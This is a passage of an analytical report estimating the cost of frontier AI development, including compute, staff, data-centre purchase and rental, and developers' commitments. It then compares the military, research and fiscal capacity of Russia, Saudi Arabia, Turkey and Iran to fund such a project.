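The state's laboratory would still need a lot of inference. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data both require a model to generate large amounts of text. Researchers also have to run each candidate model on large sets of test questions to see whether it has improved. The companies presumably count all this as development, in which case the estimates above already include it.

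Research agents, a newer need, are models that write code, start experiments and analyse the results with little supervision. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued OpenAI researchers' use of such agents for programming at the prices that outside customers pay. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research accounted for about 12 per cent of its research and development computing during one week in July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If that week was typical and half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing went on development, the agents' work cost about $0.6 billion in the quarter. The 12 per cent may include experiments that the agents started as well as the running of the agents themselves.

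A state could let its researchers use a commercial model, at least at first. This would save money, but the project would then depend on a foreign company continuing to sell access. Anthropic's sudden withdrawal of two models in June 2026 shows the risk. To avoid this risk, the state would have to use its own weaker model as the research agent. It would then need more staff or more time, because its researchers would have less capable help than those at the leading developers.

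### Staff and data

Salaries are a considerable expense on top of computing, but their relative size varies by company. Staff cost 34 per cent as much as development computing at MiniMax and 39 per cent as much at Z.ai, counting sales staff and managers as well as researchers. For OpenAI, Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which published the leaked accounts, gives research and development expenses of $7.8 billion for 2024. Subtracting the $5 billion spent on development computing leaves $2.8 billion for researchers, data and everything else, or 56 per cent of the computing cost.

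The same subtraction is harder to interpret for 2025. OpenAI's research and development expenses that year exceeded its payments to Microsoft for that purpose by $8.6 billion, but part of the difference must have gone to other cloud companies.

Anthropic also has large costs other than computing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Subtracting computing and $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations leaves $5.7 billion. That includes sales costs and the share of revenue that Anthropic passes on to cloud companies, neither of which a state would have to pay.

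Part of the pay is in company shares, which a government laboratory would have to replace with cash. Anthropic's official result for the quarter was a loss of nearly $0.6 billion. Its adjusted profit, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charges, was about $2.5 billion, or 15 per cent of revenue. The donations account for $2 billion of the difference, so share-based pay was about $1.1 billion.

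Data costs are the hardest to find. Developers pay publishers for licences and experts to write problems and grade answers, but Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't list these payments separately. They probably fall under other costs, which came to $86 million in nine months at MiniMax and $48 million in six months at Z.ai. Those amounts also cover marketing and offices, so both companies probably spent much less than that on data. A state might get some material free from its own archives and universities, but it would still have to pay people to write good training tasks.

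### Yearly development cost, 2024 to 2027

The estimates below include the cost of development computing, researchers, data and other research, but not of serving customers or buying computers. Each year's low figure is based on Anthropic's spending and the high figure on OpenAI's. Developers that trail these two leaders, such as Z.ai, spend far less.

| Year | Low | High | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
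| 2024 | $2 billion | $8 billion | Low estimated from reported computing; high from leaked accounts |
| 2025 | $5.5 billion | $19 billion | Same as for 2024 |
| 2026 | $19 billion | $50 billion | Estimate from nine months of spending and from a commitment |
| 2027 | $47 billion | $150 billion | Projection |

The low figures add a third to the cost of development computing to cover staff and data, in line with the Chinese companies. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development computing in 2025, or 60 per cent of its total computing cost. Assuming the same share for 2024 gives $1.5 billion. Computing will cost $28.7 billion in 2026 if the fourth quarter costs as much as the third, and the low figure is based on half of this being for development. The true share is probably higher, because serving customers took less than a third of computing in the first half of the year.

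The high figures for 2024 and 2025 are OpenAI's research and development expenses. The 2026 estimate starts with $32 billion for development, which is 64 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing. It then adds 56 per cent of that $32 billion for other research costs, the same proportion as in 2024. If development received half of the computing money instead, the total would be $39 billion.

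Denain and Wu's study offers a rough check. If final runs take a tenth of development computing, the $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion estimated for Grok 4 would imply $5 billion to $12 billion of development computing in 2025. Anthropic's $4.1 billion falls just below that range and OpenAI's $8 billion to $11 billion falls inside it. The fit is looser for 2026. The largest final run cost between $0.6 billion and $2.9 billion, which would imply $6 billion to $29 billion, but the two companies' development computing comes to between $14 billion and $32 billion. Either the largest run was near the top of its range or final runs now take less than a tenth of development computing.

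For 2027, the low figure is based on Anthropic's signed contracts, which commit it to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, nearly all of it for computing. Half of that is about $35 billion, and adding a third for staff and data gives $47 billion. The high figure of $150 billion assumes that OpenAI's spending triples again, and it is the least certain number in the table. OpenAI's projected cash loss for 2027 is $57 billion to $63 billion, so customers would have to cover most of that development spending on top of the cost of serving them. If spending only doubled, the high figure would be $100 billion.

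## The capital cost of the computers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing by the year from companies that own the machines. A state that cannot rent at that scale, because suppliers are sold out or sanctions prevent it, has to buy the whole cluster, even if a training run uses only a small part of the cluster's working life.

Grok 4's developer trained it on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At roughly $50,000 each, a price that includes the building, they would cost $5 billion. Epoch AI puts the run at 246 million chip-hours, equivalent to 28,000 chips working for a year. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, the run used up about $0.45 billion of the cluster's value, or 9 per cent of the purchase price.

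A state with plans beyond a single training run would also use the computers for other development work. If final runs use a tenth of development computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a year of development that includes a run of Grok 4's size would need about 2.5 billion chip-hours. That would occupy 280,000 H100-equivalents for the full year, and buying them would cost $14 billion.

### What a one-gigawatt data centre costs

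Companies usually describe an AI data centre by its electrical power. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The gigawatt refers to IT power, the most that the servers and network can draw, excluding cooling. That much power can run about 6,600 of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets, which together have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100 chips.

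According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, $26 billion of the $38 billion pays for servers and the network that links them. The other $12 billion pays for construction, including land and electrical substations.

Published prices per gigawatt vary partly because they refer to different kinds of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which is almost the same as $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, because IT power is about 1.14 times server power. The price is about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling. A government offered "one gigawatt" for $30 billion should therefore expect about a fifth fewer chips than in Epoch AI's $38 billion model.

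Electricity makes up most of the operating cost. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71 per cent of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. This gives an electricity bill of about $590 million a year. Maintenance, staff, taxes and water account for the rest of the operating cost.

The model is for a large American technology company building in the United States, with tax breaks and a strong bargaining position. A state buying its first cluster would probably pay more for the servers. It might save on construction. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre costs $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States. At that rate, a state would save $4 billion on a gigawatt, about a tenth of the total.

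### From purchase price to yearly cost

To add a price paid once to costs paid every year, Epoch AI converts the price into equal yearly payments. Suppose a buyer borrows the price P at an interest rate r and repays it with a payment A at the end of each of n years. A payment made k years from now is worth A/(1+r)^k today, and all the payments together must be worth P:

P = A/(1+r) + A/(1+r)^2 + … + A/(1+r)^n

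The right-hand side is a geometric series, and it adds up to A × (1 − (1+r)^−n) / r. Dividing A by P and multiplying top and bottom by (1+r)^n gives the capital recovery factor:

A/P = r(1+r)^n / ((1+r)^n − 1)

The factor is the share of the purchase price that the buyer must pay each year to repay the loan with interest. It rises if the computers have a shorter life or the interest rate is higher.

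Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. For r it takes the average cost of capital in the computer services industry. A rate of 8 per cent would give these factors if servers last about five and a quarter years and buildings about twelve and a half, although other combinations also fit. The yearly cost of the $38 billion site is then:

26 × 0.24 + 12 × 0.13 + 0.9 = $8.7 billion

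Epoch AI's own total is $8.5 billion. The small difference comes from rounding and from land, which Epoch AI treats separately because it does not wear out.

The life of the hardware matters a great deal. The calculation below keeps the 8 per cent rate and changes only the life of the servers and network:

| Life of servers and network | Factor | Their yearly cost | Total with buildings and operation | Epoch AI's total |
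|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.39 | $10.1 billion | $12.6 billion | about $13 billion |
| 5¼ years | 0.24 | $6.2 billion | $8.7 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 7 years | 0.19 | $5.0 billion | $7.5 billion | about $7 billion |

Chips stop being competitive before they stop working, which may well take seven years. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it grows 35-fold in three years. A state that wants to match the size of the leaders' training runs should therefore budget about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, while one that accepts a long delay could budget $7 billion.

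The interest rate matters less. If the servers and buildings last just as long, a government would pay about $8.0 billion a year if it borrowed at 5 per cent and about $10.6 billion at 15 per cent.

### The price of matching a leading fleet

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic is the main user, had about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates its cost at $35 billion, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database*. That is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including a share of the servers, network, building and land.

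New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Nvidia's newer chips do more computing per watt, and because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, they also do more per dollar. By Epoch AI's count in late 2026, the Colossus 2 campus in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX), had 1.475 million H100-equivalents on 1,246 megawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $47 billion, or $32,000 per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.019 million H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts and would cost $31,000 for each at the same rate.

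These unit prices are estimates, because Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site. Amazon may have paid less for chips of its own design. For a state buying from Nvidia, $32,000 is the better estimate, if the state can get current-generation chips.

Epoch AI has estimated the computing that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, with ranges that have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure. The last two columns give the cost of buying an equal fleet:

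| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | At $50,000 | At $32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | $87 billion | $56 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | $79 billion | $51 billion |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | $60 billion | $38 billion |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | $50 billion | $32 billion |
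| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | $31 billion | $20 billion |

Matching even the fifth-ranked fleet would have cost about $31 billion at New Carlisle's price, or $20 billion with newer chips. Developers also use these fleets to serve customers, so a state that wanted only to develop models could use fewer machines than the developer it was trying to match.

The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that figure and the mix of chips Nvidia had sold. Anthropic's figure is based on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because their shares of their parent companies' chips are guesses. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres.

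When a company discloses nothing about a site, Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite photographs, measures their fans and works out how much heat they can remove. For one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in the building permit. Epoch AI expects such estimates of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

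### How far the target moved in 2026

The largest campus had about 470,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, and a year later Colossus 2 had three times as many. The leading developers' fleets probably grew even faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would give each about four times the computing power it had a year earlier. At $38 billion per gigawatt, each fleet would cost $190 billion to $230 billion to buy.

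The fifth-ranked fleet at the end of 2026 is harder to estimate, partly because SpaceXAI now rents much of its capacity to Anthropic. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the fifth-ranked fleet also tripled in 2026, it would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and cost $59 billion at $32,000 each, up from $31 billion a year earlier. Cheaper computing would have offset only part of the growth.

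Construction also takes time. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, the time from breaking ground to one gigawatt of facility power ranged from one to 3.6 years. A state might have started building a data centre at the end of 2025 to match the fifth-ranked fleet as it stood then. If construction took two years and that fleet tripled each year, the data centre would open with one-ninth of the computing power needed to match it.

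A state might instead buy only enough machines for one run, but that number is growing too. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that, if past growth held, the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would cost $80 billion at $32,000 each. The projections of run costs for 2027 suggest a smaller cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, a $6 billion run lasting a hundred days would need 1.25 million H100s, which would cost about $40 billion to buy. A $1.7 billion run of the same length would need about 350,000, which would cost about $11 billion. The state could buy half as many chips if it let the run take twice as long, but it would then release the model later.

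### Renting instead of buying

Anthropic's deals with SpaceX provide the clearest price for a very large cluster rented at short notice. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives the terms as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $15 billion a year and up to $45 billion in total.

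If the rent covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would pay $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, as much as it would cost to buy one at New Carlisle's price. The rented part of Colossus 2 would have to add another 300,000 H100-equivalents to lower the rent to about $2.85 an hour for each, close to the market price of an H100 in October 2026. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

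*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX from May to October were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. A year of that rent would pay for a one-gigawatt data centre.

Owning an H100 costs much less than renting one. One gigawatt powers about 690,000 H100s, so at $8.5 billion a year, each costs its owner about $1.40 an hour. Epoch AI's older model of a smaller H100 site implies about $1.80. The market rent in October 2026 was $2.74. The difference covers idle time and the cloud company's expenses and profit.

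Buying has become more attractive as rents have risen. At Epoch AI's cost per watt, an H100 with its share of the building costs about $55,000. Ignoring interest and resale value, buying would have paid for itself after four years of continuous use at the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour, and after 2.4 years at the October 2026 rent. A state would do better to buy if it wants a permanent laboratory and can raise the money, and to rent if it wants a single model.

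A tenant that rents a cluster could lose it before a training run finishes. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreements on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027, and a run like Grok 4's on 100,000 H100s takes over three months. Anthropic has other suppliers, but a state with one lease would have nowhere to move its work.

#### What Anthropic's commitments count

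Press reports of Anthropic's long-term commitments range from $276 billion to $901 billion. The company's share-listing documents contain several totals, which cover different contracts and dates:

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for Google-designed chips in 2028–31 |
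| About $800 billion | Purchases and leases in the October filing, probably with some allowance for overlap |
| $895 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 2 November |
| $901 billion | The same, in the amendment of 10 November |

The smallest total comes from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic owes this amount whether or not it uses the capacity.

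The $567 billion is the upper end of Forlini's range. Forlini dates the $417 billion part to 31 December 2025, but this can't be right, because *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases yet to start at that date. Anthropic must have signed most of the deals in 2026.

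*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the figure of roughly $800 billion. By the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases yet to start, and it then added about $245 billion. These add up to about $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories overlap, so the true total is lower.

The October filing left the total blank, and the November amendments filled it in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Of the $895 billion in the earlier amendment, $214 billion either depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing or could still be cancelled.

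These totals include cloud services, buildings, power contracts of up to 20 years and chip leases of about five, so none of them is the price of the computers alone. Anthropic itself spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Developers and cloud companies borrow the money for construction, using Anthropic's promise to pay rent as security.

A state could use the same arrangement to spread the cost over many years, if lenders trusted it to keep paying. Saudi Arabia might manage this, but Russia and Iran could hardly do so under sanctions, even if someone agreed to sell them the chips.

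### Memory and chip prices in 2026

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked next to the processor so that the processor can fetch a model's parameters quickly. Epoch AI estimates that this memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. If the other components had cost the same throughout, memory costs per chip would have risen 57 per cent and total component costs 30 per cent. Newer chips carry more memory, so these figures overstate the rise in the price of memory itself.

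Buyers may face a smaller increase, because Nvidia sells its chips for far more than the components cost and could absorb some of the rise. If components made up a quarter of the selling price, passing on a 30 per cent increase in their cost in full would raise a chip's price by about 7.5 per cent. Memory in the servers' ordinary processors and storage would add to the increase.

Chip rents rose steeply in 2026. They are better evidence of scarcity, though they reflect demand for whole chips as well as the cost of memory. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's capacity to generate text with AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

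Epoch AI's $38 billion estimate dates from May, so a state ordering at the end of 2026 should allow for a higher price. A 20 per cent rise in the price of servers and networks would add $5.2 billion to the initial cost of one gigawatt and about $1.2 billion to the annual cost.

A state that cannot buy from Nvidia could try the Chinese company Huawei, whose CloudMatrix384 is a large cabinet system of AI chips. According to ChinaTalk, it costs about $8 million, against $2.6 million for Nvidia's 72-chip cabinet, and has nearly twice the computing power but uses four times the electricity. The same amount of computing would therefore cost at least 50% more in hardware and use twice the power, so the state would need roughly twice as much data-centre capacity.

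## What Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Iran have to spend

A state has to pay for imported AI chips in dollars or another currency the seller accepts, using money it hasn't already promised to soldiers, pensioners or lenders. Russia has by far the largest military budget of the four states, but most of it goes on the war in Ukraine. Saudi Arabia spends less than half as much on its military but can freely convert its money into dollars. Turkey can also buy dollars, but its budget is much smaller. Iran has the least money, and sanctions restrict its use.

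### Military expenditure

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute compiles the standard international figures on military spending. SIPRI (2026) gives the totals for 2025 in dollars at market exchange rates:

| State | 2024, at 2025 prices | 2025 | Change after inflation | Share of GDP in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $179 billion | $190 billion | +5.9% | 7.5% |
| Saudi Arabia | $82 billion | $83.2 billion | +1.4% | 6.5% |
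| Turkey | $28 billion | $30.0 billion | +7.2% | 1.9% |
| Iran | $7.8 billion | $7.4 billion | −5.6% | 2.1% |

The 2024 column is calculated from the 2025 totals and the growth rates. It shows how much each state's spending changed in real terms, but it differs from the dollar totals of the time because prices and exchange rates have changed since.

SIPRI's figures for military expenditure include salaries, operations, construction, research, military aid and the pensions of military personnel, as well as weapons. They also include paramilitary forces that have the training and equipment for military operations, but exclude civil defence, veterans' benefits and policing. SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) discourages the term "arms spending" because weapons are usually a minority of the total. A government that wanted to pay for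 computers out of its defence budget would therefore find much of the money already committed to wages, pensions and running costs.

SIPRI marks the Russian and Saudi figures as estimates but not the Iranian one, which is probably the least complete of the four. Iran pays for parts of its drone and missile programmes outside the official military budget, often with oil revenue, and the $7.4 billion excludes this money. Zubaida Karim, a SIPRI researcher, says the official figures "almost certainly understate" what Iran spends, but SIPRI does not estimate by how much.

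For 2026 and 2027, the Russian and Saudi budgets give an idea of what has changed:

| State | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, "National defence" chapter | 12.1 trillion roubles ($148 billion) planned | 17.1 trillion roubles ($208 billion) |
| Saudi Arabia, military spending | 254 billion riyals ($68 billion) expected | 263 billion riyals ($70 billion) |

Russia has probably far exceeded its 2026 military spending plan. Meduza's *Putin signs Russia’s 2027–2029 budget, which allocates a record 17.1 trillion rubles* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that military spending in 2026 could approach 17 trillion roubles. If so, the 17.1 trillion planned for 2027 would keep spending roughly level. Dollar values depend on the conversion date. The table uses the late November rate of about 82 roubles to the dollar, while The Moscow Times' *Government Raises 2027 Military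 Spending by 27%, Budget Documents Show* (2026) valued the same 17.1 trillion at $203 billion in September.

The "National defence" chapter is narrower than SIPRI's definition of military spending. Cooper's study for SIPRI, *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (2026), adds military pensions, the National Guard and other items from elsewhere in the budget. These items came to 2.2 trillion roubles for 2027 under the previous year's plans. Adding them to the new defence chapter gives about 19.3 trillion roubles, or $235 billion.

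The Saudi figures come from Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). They are well below SIPRI's $83.2 billion for 2025, but SIPRI's estimate probably includes forces that the Saudi finance ministry lists under other headings, so the gap is not evidence of a cut. For Turkey and Iran, SIPRI's 2025 totals are still the best basis for comparison.

### Research spending and the two exchange rates

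An AI project could also draw on research money. Gross domestic expenditure on research and development (GERD) is the total that government, firms and universities spend on research within a country. Turkey's statistics office counted 377.5 billion lira for 2023, about $16 billion or 1.42 per cent of GDP. The Saudi statistics authority counted 22.6 billion riyals, or $6 billion, for the same year. Russia spends close to 1 per cent of its GDP on research, which came to roughly $20 billion in 2023. UNESCO put Iran's share at around 0.8 per cent in the late 2010s. If that share still holds, Iran spends a little under $3 billion a year.

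Governments control only part of gross domestic expenditure on research and development (GERD). The Russian state funds about two-thirds of the country's research, which came to some $13 billion in 2023, while in Turkey firms fund more than the government does. Adding GERD to military expenditure would count military research twice, because both figures include it.

The size of these budgets in dollars depends on the exchange rate used. The market rate, which is the price of dollars on the currency market, is the right one for chips, because Nvidia charges a Turkish buyer in dollars. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods and services in both countries. It is better for local salaries and building work, which are cheaper in all four states than in the United States.

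Russia's GDP in dollars is nearly three times as large at the purchasing power parity (PPP) rate as at the market rate. One per cent of its 2025 GDP was about 2.1 trillion roubles, which is $25 billion at the market rate of 84 roubles to the dollar and $71 billion at the PPP rate of roughly 30. A researcher's salary of 2.5 million roubles costs the state about $30,000 at the market rate, but buys roughly what $83,000 would buy in the United States.

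PPP is therefore a fair guide to how many scientists Russia can employ, but a poor guide to how many chips it can import. Servers and networks make up most of a data centre's cost, so a state has to convert most of the bill at the market exchange rate. PPP may mislead even about scientists, because a state has to compete with foreign salaries to keep the best AI researchers.

Even a budget converted at the market exchange rate can overstate what a state under sanctions can buy abroad. According to SIPRI, Russia now imports advanced components through countries that haven't joined the sanctions, but the new suppliers charge more. Iran has several exchange rates, and the official ones value the rial more highly than the open market does, so a budget converted at an official rate overstates what Iran can buy abroad.

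Exchange rates also change between a budget's approval and the purchase. In September 2025, Russia's economy ministry forecast an average of 95.8 roubles to the dollar in 2027. At that rate, the 2027 defence budget would be worth $178 billion instead of $208 billion.

### Russia

Cooper's breakdown of the 2025 budget is the best guide to where Russia's military money goes. It totals 16.0 trillion roubles, and the dollar column below uses the exchange rate implied by SIPRI's $190 billion:

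| Part of Russia's military expenditure, 2025 | Trillion roubles | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Classified part of the defence chapter | 10.69 | $127 billion |
| Published part of the defence chapter | 2.88 | $34 billion |
| Pensions and social payments | 1.40 | $17 billion |
| National Guard and border service | 0.64 | $8 billion |
| Housing, health, education and other items | 0.35 | $4 billion |

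Russia's finance ministry publishes the total for the defence chapter but only some of its lines. Cooper calculates the classified part by subtracting the published lines from the total. It grew from about 73 per cent of the chapter in 2024 to 79 per cent in 2025. The published line for applied defence research is only 25 billion roubles ($0.3 billion), so nearly all military research must be in the classified part. Russia could move a billion dollars, less than 1 per cent of the classified spending, from weapons to a secret AI project without any visible change in the budget.

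It is unclear whether Russia has a billion dollars to reallocate. In December 2025, the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said that his ministry's spending that year was 7.3 per cent of GDP, including 2.2 points that did not go directly on the war. The remaining 5.1 points are equivalent to $130 billion, or 70 per cent of the ministry's spending. The 2.2 points, equivalent to $56 billion, had to cover everything else the ministry does, and that spending was already under pressure, having fallen from 2.7 per cent of GDP in 2024.

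Belousov also claimed to have saved nearly 1 trillion roubles, about $12 billion, by cutting and postponing spending. This shows that the ministry can find large sums when it has to. But the savings went to the war, and the ministry would find it harder to make more cuts for a computing project because it has already made the easiest ones.

The war also costs money that doesn't appear in the military total. In 2025, regional governments spent about half a trillion roubles on payments to new recruits and a similar amount on compensation for the wounded and the families of the dead. Federal funding for occupied parts of Ukraine, including Crimea, was another 0.44 trillion. Together these come to about $17 billion.

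#### Deficit and debt

The Russian government planned a deficit of 3.8 trillion roubles for 2026 and now expects 7.3 trillion (about $89 billion, or 3.2 per cent of GDP), according to The Moscow Times' *Government Submits 3-Year Budget to State Duma* (2026). Analysts quoted in the article consider deficits of up to 4 or 5 per cent of GDP manageable. But the government has repeatedly missed its targets, and the planned fall to 5.4 trillion roubles in 2027 depends on the war costing no more than expected.

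Russia is raising taxes on investment income, online purchases from abroad, and mining and metal companies to pay for its 2027 budget. *State Duma Approves 2027-29 Budget With Record Military Spending* (The Moscow Times, 2026) lists the rates. Prokopenko (2026), in *Who Is Funding Russia’s War in the 2027 Budget?*, compares the new budget with the previous year's plan for 2027. Defence spending rises by 3.6 trillion roubles but total spending by only 2.7 trillion, so 0.9 trillion has to come out of the rest of the budget. Defence makes up 35 per cent of federal spending, or 44 per cent with the police and security services included.

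By Cooper's figures, the 2026 budget for civilian social spending was already about a quarter lower than in 2020, after inflation. A new project would have to compete with pensions and hospitals as well as with the army.

Borrowing is expensive for Russia. Its central bank kept its main interest rate at 17 per cent or more for most of 2025, though it has since been cutting the rate. The government budgeted 3.9 trillion roubles for servicing its debt in 2026, almost a third as much as for the defence chapter. Western sanctions keep it out of the main dollar bond markets, so it borrows mostly from banks and investors at home. The roubles it borrows can pay for salaries and construction, but the state has to exchange them for foreign currency to import chips.

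#### Savings and foreign currency

Russia's National Wealth Fund is a reserve of oil and gas revenue. When oil sells above a set price, the finance ministry uses the extra revenue to buy foreign currency for the fund, and when oil sells below it, the ministry draws on the fund to support the budget. The 2027 budget lowers this price to $50 a barrel. Prokopenko explains that the change lets the government preserve its remaining savings by covering the deficit with bonds, but it doesn't create any new money.

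In September 2026 the fund held 3.9 trillion roubles ($48 billion) in assets it could spend quickly, down from 8.8 trillion in February 2022. That would cover only about half of the 2026 deficit. These assets are largely Chinese yuan and gold. Russia could use the yuan to buy Chinese chips, such as Huawei's, without going through the dollar system. The rest of the fund is in company shares and long-term projects, which would take time to sell.

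The reserves of Russia's central bank are larger on paper, but Western governments froze about $300 billion of them in 2022, and Russia cannot spend that money. SIPRI reports that Ukraine received $37.9 billion in 2025 from loans that its allies plan to repay with the interest on the frozen assets.

Russia still earns foreign currency from exports. In September 2025, the economy ministry forecast that the country would earn $48 billion more abroad in 2026 than it paid out, counting trade, services and income. Oil prices rose after Israel and the United States launched a war against Iran in early 2026, and Cooper expected the rise to ease pressure on Russia's budget considerably. Much of this income belongs to companies rather than the state, and buyers in China and India often pay in their own currencies. Even so, this income is a better guide than the frozen reserves to what Russia could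 spend abroad each year.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has fewer problems using its budget to buy chips. Its central bank keeps the riyal at 3.75 to the dollar, oil exports bring in dollars, and foreign banks and investors lend to the government. A billion riyals is worth $267 million as long as the fixed rate holds. The central bank has more than $400 billion in foreign reserves, but it needs a large part of them to defend that rate.

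Saudi Arabia's 2027 budget allows spending of 1,392 billion riyals ($371 billion). Education, health, social development and municipal services take 39 per cent, and the military takes about 19 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for defence in Russia's federal budget. Much of the Saudi military money is committed in advance, because the kingdom buys most of its major weapons abroad under multi-year contracts.

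The security situation has also worsened. When the cabinet approved the budget on 24 November, Saudi aircraft were attacking areas of Yemen held by the Houthi movement, which was firing missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia. On the same day, the Saudi-led coalition reported an attack on a tower in Riyadh's financial district. Xinhua reports that Saudi Arabia plans to increase military spending by only about 9 billion riyals ($2.4 billion) in 2027. A longer war would probably cost more, and could make it harder to insure and staff large data centres there.

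Saudi Arabia expects a deficit of 245 billion riyals ($65 billion) in 2026, or 4.9 per cent of GDP. For 2027 it plans a deficit of 191 billion riyals, which Hürriyet Daily News' *Saudi Arabia approves $371 billion budget for 2027* converts to $50.8 billion, or 3.6 per cent of GDP. Both deficits are larger shares of GDP than Russia's for the same years, but Saudi Arabia can carry them more easily because it can borrow in dollars and on good terms. Its finance minister, Mohammed Aljadaan, said about nine-tenths of the debt has a fixed interest rate and more than half of it was borrowed at less than 3 per cent.

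MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's financing costs rise by 31 per cent in the 2027 budget and that the government is cutting utility subsidies to compensate. The kingdom could borrow dollars to pay for a large computing project, but that would add to a debt that already forces it to cut other spending.

#### The Public Investment Fund

Saudi Arabia can also draw on its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, which reported assets of about $913 billion at the end of 2024, more than twice the kingdom's yearly budget. Unlike the Russian fund, it invests actively, buying companies and starting new ones, including the AI company HUMAIN.

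Only a small part of the $913 billion would be available at short notice. The fund has invested most of its money at home, in large stakes in Saudi companies and in building projects such as Neom, a new city in the north-west. It couldn't sell Neom before it is finished, and selling a large block of shares on the Saudi stock exchange would push down the price. Its foreign shares are easier to sell. The fund can also borrow against its assets, and it receives dividends from companies such as the state oil producer Aramco, though these fall when oil revenue does.

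The fund's size is a better guide to how much it could borrow and invest over several years than to how much it could pay next month. Spending over several years suits data centres, because builders pay for them in stages. But the fund also has to finish the projects it has already started.

### Turkey

Turkey's military spending of $30.0 billion is less than a sixth of Russia's, but a larger share of it is already meant for technology. In 2025 Turkey allocated $6.6 billion, or 22 per cent of the total, to a fund that supports its arms industry, 25 per cent more than in 2024. SIPRI names investment in the arms industry as the main reason for Turkey's higher spending, ahead of its operations in Iraq, Somalia and Syria.

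The arms fund is the most obvious source of military money for an AI project, because it exists to develop equipment at home. But drone, aircraft and missile programmes already compete for that money, so the government would have to add more or delay some of them.

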